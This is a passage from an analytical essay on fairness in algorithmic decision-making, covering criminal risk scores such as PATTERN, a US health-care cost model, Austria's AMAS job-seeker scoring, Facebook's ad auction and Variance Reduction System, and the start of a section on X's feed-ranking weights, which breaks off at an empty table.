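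Choosing a threshold is also a value judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A court that accepts a ratio of 2.6 should detain anyone whose risk of reoffending is above about 28%, while a court that accepts 15 should detain anyone above about 6%.

A third objection is that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ widely between groups even when the scores are accurate and the base rates and thresholds are the same. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk above 40%, and two groups of 100 people both have an average risk of 30%. In the first group, everyone's risk is exactly 30%, so the court detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In the second, 50 people have a risk of 10% and 50 have a risk of 50%. The court detains the riskier 50, of whom 25 would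 not have reoffended. Seventy people in this group would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 25/70, or 36%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue against requiring equal false positive rates, but they also show that calibration is a weak test of fairness. An official who wanted to release every white defendant could ignore individual information and give each of them the average risk score for white defendants. The scores would be calibrated, and every white defendant would be released if the threshold for detention were above that average. Lenders who practised redlining similarly judged applicants by their neighbourhood, and so overlooked creditworthy people who lived there. An auditor therefore has to examine how a tool produces its scores, as well as how the scores compare with outcomes.

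### PATTERN and equal accuracy

The First Step Act of 2018 required US federal prisons to use a tool to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the Justice Department to review that tool each year, including its racial and ethnic neutrality. The tool, PATTERN, places prisoners in one of four risk levels. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days of programmes, and those at the two lower levels can earn another five. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditor, explains that prisoners at the two higher levels must also petition the warden before using their credits.

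One argument for calling PATTERN neutral is that it is about as accurate for one race as for another. The latest official review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), gives this claim some support. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year and measures accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The table shows the results for men over three years, where reoffending means any return to federal custody or any arrest, except arrests for most traffic offences.

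| Group | AUC | Higher-risk men who reoffended | False positive rate | Reoffending compared with white men with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 72% | 19% | – |
| Black | 0.75 | 66% | 41% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 66% | 23% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 0.73 | 83% | 41% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 0.86 | 67% | 12% | 9.3 points lower |

An AUC calculated within a group measures only how well the tool ranks that group's members against each other, so a tool can have similar AUCs across groups without being neutral. If an official added 20 points to every Black man's score, the ranking and AUC among Black men would stay the same, but many more of them would lose the additional credits.

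The last column is a better test, and PATTERN fails it. Black, Hispanic and Asian men reoffend less often than white men with the same score, so the tool overstates their risk relative to white men. It understates the risk of Native American men. For Black men, the bias reverses on PATTERN's separate scale for violent crime, where they were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

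The National Institute of Justice says that these results raise "a clear concern" about neutrality, but that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. That is true, but it is a better defence of COMPAS than of PATTERN. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and so could not also have had equal error rates, whereas PATTERN's general scale for men is not calibrated and does not have equal error rates either. If the police also arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, the scale overstates Black men's relative risk of committing crimes by even more than these figures suggest. The prison service is working on a measure that uses convictions instead of arrests.

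In 2022 the Justice Department moved the boundaries between the risk levels on the general scale. In an article about who could qualify for early release, Connecticut Public (2022) reported that the department estimated the effect as an increase of 36% for Black men and 26% for Hispanic men. Moving a boundary changes the consequences of a score but not how often people with that score reoffend. The 2024 review found that the overstatement of Black men's risk had grown slightly since the previous year's review.

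Separate formulas for each race could correct the scores, but they would face the same legal obstacle as race-specific thresholds. PATTERN already uses separate scales for men and women, and there is a good statistical reason to do so. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for treating sex and race differently. It concludes from an experiment with human participants that a test of whether a tool treats similar people alike should consider age and sex but ignore race.

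According to GAO, the version of PATTERN introduced in 2022 was still the latest in January 2026. The most recent review of its neutrality listed in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* was from 2024.

### Choosing between imperfect tools

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing between three tools for pretrial release decisions. Tool A is fairly accurate but more likely to overstate the risk of Black and male defendants. Tool B has no such bias but is slightly less accurate for everyone. Tool C is as accurate as A and as neutral as B, but it needs much more sensitive personal data, so choosing it would sacrifice privacy instead of accuracy for the sake of neutrality.

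They criticise regulators for demanding accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, and then condemning developers for giving up any one of the three. They do not say that one tool is best, but where the law sets no clear priority, they would accept a tool as "fair enough" if its developers had weighed the trade-offs deliberately.

This would protect careful developers from criticism they would have faced whatever they chose. But both A and B would pass if their developers had been equally careful, and a Black defendant with an inflated score from A may reasonably ask why the court didn't choose B. Bambauer and Zarsky's defence also doesn't cover needlessly biased tools, which they think regulators may properly target. PATTERN's defenders would therefore need to show that correcting its scores would make something else worse.

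A court can also relax its criteria and accept some inequality on each. In the earlier example, the base rates were 0.5 and 0.3, and both groups had a false negative rate of 40% and a higher-risk rating that was right 60% of the time. The false positive rates were 23 percentage points apart. If the rating were right 65% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second, the false positive rates would be 32% and 21%, a gap of 11 points. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the best attainable combinations of fairness and a decision maker's own goal for yes-or-no decisions like these. Relaxing the criteria doesn't remove the legal problem, however. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that if a court only limits the gap in false positive rates, the best rule still applies a threshold to each group, and the thresholds can differ by race.

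Judges can depart from a score, so its effect also depends on how they would decide without it. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the choice between the three tools should change if unaided judges tend to be less accurate and more biased. The court should at least compare each tool with unaided judges in that case, since even Tool A might reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly held in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment in Virginia in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines that used a risk tool. Defendants handled by those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released as defendants handled by other agencies, and those released were less risky on average.

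GAO found that federal prison staff completed the first risk assessment on time for only about 75% of the 57,902 people who entered between June 2022 and March 2024.

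## Choosing what to predict in health care and job support

Developers of risk scores for defendants predict arrests because no database records who really committed a crime. Developers in other fields make similar substitutions, which can decide who gets help before anyone considers a neutrality constraint. One American health score tried to find the patients who needed the most care by predicting what patients would cost. Austria's public employment service planned to decide whom to support by predicting who would find work.

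### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to help choose patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. They had its inputs and predictions, which outsiders can rarely see in a commercial product, as well as the patients' later health records.

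The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The developer had left race out of the inputs. The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. The score was roughly calibrated for cost, with about equally reliable predictions for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

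Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and distrust between patients and doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white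 doctors. A more accurate cost model would not have helped, because the lower spending was real.

To estimate how many Black patients the score missed, the researchers simulated swaps. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance, and it never moved sick white patients up from below the line, so the widely quoted 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would do.

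### Three targets, three lists of patients

The researchers' second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the share of each total that the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

| What the model predicts | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected patients |
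|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the model's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those it selects. The switch makes the model about a quarter worse if the hospital measures success by total costs, but about 40% better if it measures success by chronic conditions.

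Predicting cost had some justification, since the programme exists partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and there is no single measure of health. An actuarial review of the ten most widely used tools also judged their accuracy by cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care rises, so overall spending doesn't fall. Even a hospital that aimed only to save money would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable costs, and that change alone would raise the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

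Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

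### Austria's three groups of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, intended to make its advisers use a scoring system called AMAS from January 2021. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, set out how it worked. The model adds up points for a person's characteristics to get a total, s, and converts this into a probability of finding work:

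P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The reference case is a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, a steady work record and a background in services, who lives in a district with good job prospects. His total is 0.10, which gives a 52% chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. The results below apply the published coefficients to people who differ from him only in the ways listed.

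| Job seeker | Change in points | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | – | 52% |
| Man from outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 | 45% |
| Man with a health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with a health impairment | −1.51 | 20% |

Care duties lower the score only for women, so a father looking after small children loses no points. Sex affects the score less than some other factors. A thin work record takes off 0.74 points, and living in the worst type of district takes off 0.83.

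People with a chance above 66% went into the high group. The low group consisted of people with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years, according to a separate long-term estimate. Everyone else went into the middle group.

The AMS planned to reserve its more expensive support, such as training and wage subsidies, largely for the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work mostly on their own and planned cheaper outside counselling for the low group. Older people and people with health problems would therefore have received less of the expensive support if their scores put them in the low group.

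A lower score could also help. A man with a 67% chance would be in the high group, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 64% chance and be in the middle group, with better access to training. The points deducted for being a woman could therefore help or harm her, depending on which boundary she was near.

### The case for rationing by predicted benefit

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024), citing an earlier study of the system, reports that the AMS described it as "objective" and "neutral" and as a reflection of the labour market's "harsh realities".

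A better defence doesn't depend on neutrality. Every employment service has to ration expensive support, and money achieves little when it is spent on people who would have found work anyway or whom the support can't help. Advisers already judge people's prospects, and outsiders can check a published formula more easily than an adviser's impressions. The law also requires the AMS to be economical, and Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), thought it obvious that a person's prospects are relevant to finding them work efficiently. But the same law also requires the AMS to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment.

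AMAS predicted whether people would work, not how much a course or subsidy would change their chances, although predicted benefit is a defensible criterion. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in the middle group find work with a subsidy and 40 without it, while in the low group 25 of every 100 find work with it and 10 without it. The middle group has a higher employment rate, but the subsidy gets 15 more people per 100 into work in the low group and only 10 more in the middle group.

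Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption behind the plan in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. The Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which both represent workers, commissioned the study. The researchers worked out how AMAS would have grouped people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, then compared people who received support with similar people who did not, over periods of up to five years.

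| Type of support | Group with the larger gain in percentage points | Group with the larger gain relative to its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies | Low | Low |
| Temporary jobs in social enterprises | Low | Low |
| Grants for course fees | About equal | Low |
| Training courses | Middle | Low |

The comparison can't fully rule out hidden differences, such as motivation, between people who received support and people who didn't. But it is much better evidence than the share of each group in work after a scheme. Eppel and colleagues suspect that using that share made support for the low group look ineffective. The AMS did have to choose between getting the most people into work and helping those with the worst prospects when it came to training courses, but the evidence suggests that its plan for wage subsidies would have done worse at both.

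### Five years of litigation

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS from using AMAS from January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in December 2023. The Supreme Administrative Court accepted that the AMS could lawfully use the data to estimate people's prospects. But the EU's Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the people using it rely on it heavily. Giving advisers the final say was therefore not enough to make AMAS lawful, and the lower court had to establish how much the score would determine which group a person was put in.

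On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found advisers kept full authority to override the score. The data protection authority could still file an extraordinary appeal.

The AMS won in court only after it had deleted AMAS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had forced the agency to delete the system in autumn 2020, before its national launch, and that most of the investment of about €2.5 million was lost. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive AMAS, and that a developer today would probably use AI instead of regression. These rulings were about data protection, so they didn't settle whether giving the low group less support would have discriminated against older people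 or women.

### Why an accurate prediction does not settle the decision

Swedish officials also use statistical profiling, but they use it to give extra support to the people with the worst prospects. Two agencies could therefore make the same prediction about a person and treat that person in opposite ways. Weerts and colleagues conclude that an accurate prediction doesn't make the resulting decision neutral. Someone still has to choose how to use the prediction, and that choice reflects values.

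Medical clinics often double-book appointments when a model predicts that the patient won't turn up. Even if the predictions are accurate, patients from groups that miss more appointments wait longer when they do come. One study found that clinics could reduce this disparity, at a similar cost, by minimising the waiting time of whichever group would wait longest.

Weerts and colleagues also reject the assumptions that data and models are neutral. Job seekers' records, for example, reflect the support that past governments gave them. If an agency withdraws support from a group, the group's prospects may get worse, and a model trained on the new records would then accurately predict low prospects.

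EU law allows "positive action", such as preferring women for certain posts, only under strict conditions. If every correction to a model counted as positive action, many would probably be unlawful. Weerts and colleagues reply that classifying them all this way assumes the uncorrected model was neutral. A hospital that stops using a target that understates Black patients' needs is removing a disadvantage, not giving those patients preference.

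This argument works best when the target is a bad measure of what the decision maker cares about, as cost was a bad measure of health. It is harder to apply to AMAS, which predicted roughly what the AMS wanted to know. Employers' prejudice may be one reason older people find work less often, but their chances really are lower.

### Metrics that preserve existing inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* classifies fairness metrics as "bias preserving" if they take inequality already in the data as given, and "bias transforming" if they do not. For example, when recorded outcomes are unequal across groups, a perfect predictor of those outcomes satisfies equal error rates, a bias preserving metric, but fails statistical parity, a bias transforming one.

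Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that set English students' A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It fitted grades to each school's past results, so a brilliant student at a school with poor results could receive a low grade. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues argue that this fixed a technical fault but not the unequal schooling behind the past results. They think EU law is meant to correct existing inequality as well as stop new discrimination, so they recommend bias-transforming metrics. Organisations that use bias-preserving metrics may have to justify the resulting disparities.

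The health score shows that the choice of target can matter more than the choice of metric. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with a calibration test, which a perfect predictor would pass. The score passed this test with cost as the target but failed it with health.

### When a loss of accuracy is illusory

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a 2025 conference draft, Cofone challenges measured losses of accuracy because a fairer model can score worse against biased recorded labels while being more accurate about what matters. Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

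Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, and the records show that 50 in the first group and 30 in the second need extra care. One model selects exactly those 80 people. Another selects the same 80 and 20 more from the second group, which gives both groups the same selection rate.

| Possible truth | Accuracy of the model that follows the records | Accuracy of the model that selects 20 more |
|---|---|---|
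| The records are right | 100% | 90% |
| The records miss 20 people in the second group, and the model finds them all | 90% | 100% |
| The records miss 20 people in the second group, and the model picks its extra 20 at random | 90% | 86% |

When accuracy is measured against the records, the model that selects 20 more people always appears to lose 10 points. In the second row, that model is actually 10 points more accurate. In the third row, the records are just as biased, but equal selection rates make the model less accurate because it can't identify the people the records missed. Weerts and colleagues similarly warn that enforcing parity without knowing how the bias arose doesn't guarantee a more accurate result, and may overcorrect if the groups' needs really differ.

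The records are the same in all three rows, so they can't show which row is true. That requires outside evidence, such as the blood tests Obermeyer and colleagues used. Even their preferred target, chronic conditions, depends partly on diagnosis, so it can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. Cofone is right that a measured loss proves little until people agree on the label. Once they agree, the trade-off with statistical parity can return if the groups differ on that label.

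The right label also depends on what the decision is for. The AMS could have tried to predict how often older people would find work if employers didn't discriminate. That might be a fairer measure of ability for hiring, but if it were used to allocate support, it would overstate the prospects of people who face discrimination. It could put some of them in the high group, where the AMS would have left them to find work by themselves.

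## Job and housing advertisements delivered by cost and predicted response

An employer can ask Facebook to show a job advertisement to men and women alike. Facebook then uses an auction to decide which of them see it, favouring views that cost less and people who are likely to click. The ad can therefore reach far more men than women even when the employer's intent is neutral.

### How the auction chooses who sees an ad

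Each time Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose chosen audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for a result, such as a click. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Facebook bid for them. The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to respond, and the quality score rates the ad's content, including its image and text. The ad with the highest total value wins the space.

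Suppose a job ad bids 20 cents per click for every user, and all ads have the same quality score, so the score doesn't affect who wins. The table gives the remaining value per thousand views in two auctions.

| Auction | Viewer | Predicted chance of clicking on the job ad | Value of the job ad | Value of the best rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals pay more for women | Man | 1.0% | $2.00 | $1.50 | Job ad |
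| 1. Rivals pay more for women | Woman | 1.2% | $2.40 | $3.00 | Rival |
| 2. Facebook predicts fewer clicks from women | Man | 1.5% | $3.00 | $2.00 | Job ad |
| 2. Facebook predicts fewer clicks from women | Woman | 0.5% | $1.00 | $2.00 | Rival |

In both auctions, only men see the job ad. In the first, women are more interested in the job than men, but a shop will pay more to reach them. In the second, rivals value men and women equally, and the difference comes from Facebook's prediction of who will respond. An employer who looked only at who saw the ad couldn't tell whether the shop's bid or Facebook's prediction was the cause.

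### A science careers ad that reached fewer women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence of the first mechanism. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths, and advertised it on Facebook, targeting all adults in 191 countries. The site bid up to 20 cents per click, and later raised the limit to 60 cents in 29 countries where the ad had reached too few people.

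Facebook showed the ad to men 2.53 million times and to women 1.98 million times, so men received 28% more views. Among people aged 35 to 44, men received 45% more. Yet women clicked on 0.167% of views on average, compared with 0.131% for men.

Facebook therefore can't have been responding to an accurate prediction that women would click less. Women were also at least as active on the site as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not vary significantly with World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country.

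Lambrecht and Tucker then collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. The premium was clearest for women aged 25 to 44. Advertisers may bid more for women because their clicks are worth more. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping basket.

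The careers site paid about 12 cents per click for both men and women, which is consistent with this explanation. The site set the same maximum bid for both, so if it lost the more expensive auctions for women, those auctions would not appear in the average price.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they couldn't observe the auctions. The click rates also don't rule out that Facebook wrongly predicted low interest among women. Men also received more views in smaller tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, only about one view in seven went to a woman. Women there clicked less often than men, and their clicks cost nearly twice as much, so both price and predicted response may have contributed.

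### Different ads for the same audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the two mechanisms more cleanly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They first ran identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. Since the ads were identical, this supports the price-based explanation that an advertiser with little money loses more of the expensive auctions to reach women.

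They then changed the ads' content while keeping the budget and audience the same. Because the ads ran at the same time, they faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook treated the ads themselves.

One experiment advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In a similar experiment with housing ads, white users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses.

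Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an ad reaches, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white people from some regions and Black people from others. A viewer's region then indicated their race. Even a neutral ad might not reach equal numbers of white and Black people, for example if more of the Black voters on the list used Facebook, so the researchers compared ads only with each other.

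Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was learning from the first viewers' clicks or judging each ad before anyone saw it. They made the ads' pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US adults, ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female pictures. Because viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying them.

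These results show that predicted relevance can skew delivery on its own. Because the researchers wrote all the ads themselves, the results don't measure how skewed the delivery of job and housing ads is in general.

### The Variance Reduction System

Under a 2019 legal settlement, Facebook stopped American advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Such rules don't prevent skewed delivery, and Ali and colleagues point out that they can make it matter more, because an advertiser with a broader audience leaves more of the selection to Facebook. Such rules can also stop advertisers from correcting the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that they could buy equal numbers of views, but Facebook rejected the ads because a job ad may not exclude either sex.

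In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed with the US Justice Department to correct the delivery of housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad views, from any advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's views. Half the sum of the differences between them is the variance:

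variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups

Suppose men received half of all ad views in the target audience but 650 of a housing ad's first 1,000 views. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 15%, so 150 of the views would have had to go to women instead of men to match the even split.

VRS measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs. It uses a machine learning model to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer that doesn't explicitly include sex or race. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

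In the first auction in the table, VRS could get the ad to women by raising the bid for them from 20 cents to just over 25. It could also remove the disparity by cutting the bid for men to below 15 cents so that nobody would see the ad, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down.

The settlement requires Meta to keep the variance below 10% and 5% for set shares of housing ads in each four-month period.

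| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Imana and colleagues identify two weaknesses in these targets besides the risk of levelling down. First, the targets count views rather than people. If Facebook showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the views would be perfectly balanced. Second, the targets count every ad equally. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues don't claim that it does.

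An outside reviewer, paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, checks compliance. The reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies and receives no information about what advertisers pay.

### An independent test of VRS

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from the outside by running pairs of ads that were identical except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. The 36 pairs advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours and targeted audiences balanced by race and sex.

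Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without VRS.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. Delivery of those ads was therefore likely to be close to the estimate whether or not the estimate matched Meta's real baseline. The test does show that VRS made delivery more consistent between ads.

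The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate. VRS reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, an example of levelling down. The paired ads had to go to separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, and differences in competition may have affected individual results.

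The first auction helps explain the added cost. Suppose the employer pays just enough to beat the highest rival bid, which is $1.50 per thousand views by men and $3 per thousand views by women. A $30 budget can buy 20,000 views by men, but only about 13,300 views if half must be by women. With neutrality, the employer therefore gets a third fewer views for the same money, or pays about $15 more for the original 20,000.

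VRS may still cost more than it has to. Imana and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, which splits the budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same total budget, the simpler method generally reached more people in every group than VRS did. The comparison did not include ordinary delivery, so it doesn't show that neutrality can be achieved at no extra cost. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal views. In the example, $15 would buy 10,000 views by men but only 5,000 by women.

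Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where the legal targets don't apply. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, Black users accounted for 43–44% of views. With a job or credit label, they accounted for 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any correction. This test used only one ad, but it gives little reason to assume that VRS works equally well for jobs.

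### European rulings on job ads

European equality bodies have dealt with job ads directly. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, the UK, Ireland, India and South Africa. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that 91% of the people who saw the group's ads for mechanics were men. Ads for preschool teachers went mainly to women. Price competition can't easily explain both results, because if it cost more to show ads to women, both ads should have reached fewer women.

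On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the Institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it so that it didn't reinforce stereotypes.

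Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* is an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights group that brought the case. Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses sex, age, location and interests to decide who sees an ad. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

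France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

### Whether job ads should follow predicted interest

Facebook's stated aim is to show people the ads most relevant to them. This saves advertisers money and spares users ads they would ignore, and for many products it seems harmless. In one test by Ali and colleagues, an ad for country music albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. They accept that if tastes really differ, the system could be matching ads to interests as intended.

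But relevance can't justify a skew caused by price. If Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is right, women saw fewer ads for science careers because shops outbid the careers site, even though women were more interested than men.

The defence is stronger in the second auction, where Facebook's prediction may be correct. With 10,000 views, the employer can expect 150 clicks if they all go to men, but only 100 if half go to women. Showing the ad only to men excludes the 50 in every 10,000 women who would have clicked. Even if the prediction is accurate for women in general, it is wrong about those 50, and missing a job matters more than missing an album. They are also unlikely to find out. Ali and colleagues note that people can see ads meant for others by picking up a different newspaper, whereas a Facebook user can't easily look at someone else's ads.

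Clicks are also a proxy for what an employer wants, much as cost was a proxy for health in the American hospital score. If the few women who click on an ad for lumber jobs are as qualified as the men, the employer gains 50 clicks by showing the ad only to men but may lose some of its best applicants. None of these experiments measured who applied or who was hired, so they don't show how large that loss is.

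Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit ads. Ali and colleagues suggest showing such ads to a random sample of the target audience, or moving them to a separate listings service that people can search. Switching off predictions would solve the problem in the second auction, but in the first the shop would still outbid the employer for women's attention. Advertisers currently pay for those more expensive views, and they can't see how much the correction costs them because Meta doesn't tell them when VRS has changed their bids. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta share the cost.

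## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies also predict how people will respond to ordinary posts, and they use the predictions to decide what each user sees first. Nobody bids for a place in the feed, so the order depends on the predictions and on how much the company values each kind of response. Phillips-Brown quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in 2022, the year he bought Twitter, that it "must be politically neutral" to deserve public trust. Experiments on Twitter, which Musk renamed X in 2023, have found that its ranking gave some political content more reach than other political content. A ranking formula can have this effect even if it doesn't refer to politics.

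### How a feed ranks posts

X published much of the code for its main feed in August 2026, including the weights on different responses, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code, explains that X gathers a few thousand posts for each viewer. A model then makes about sixty predictions about each post, such as the probability that this viewer will like it, reply to it or report it. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

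score = Σ weight × predicted response

According to Social Media Today, X assigns a weight of 0.5 to a like, 1 to a repost, 5 to a reply, 20 to copying the link and −234 to a report. X then adjusts the totals, for example by multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75.

Suppose a viewer follows two politicians. One explains a plan for new bus routes, and the other insults the plan's supporters. The table uses invented probabilities and includes only likes and replies.

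| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
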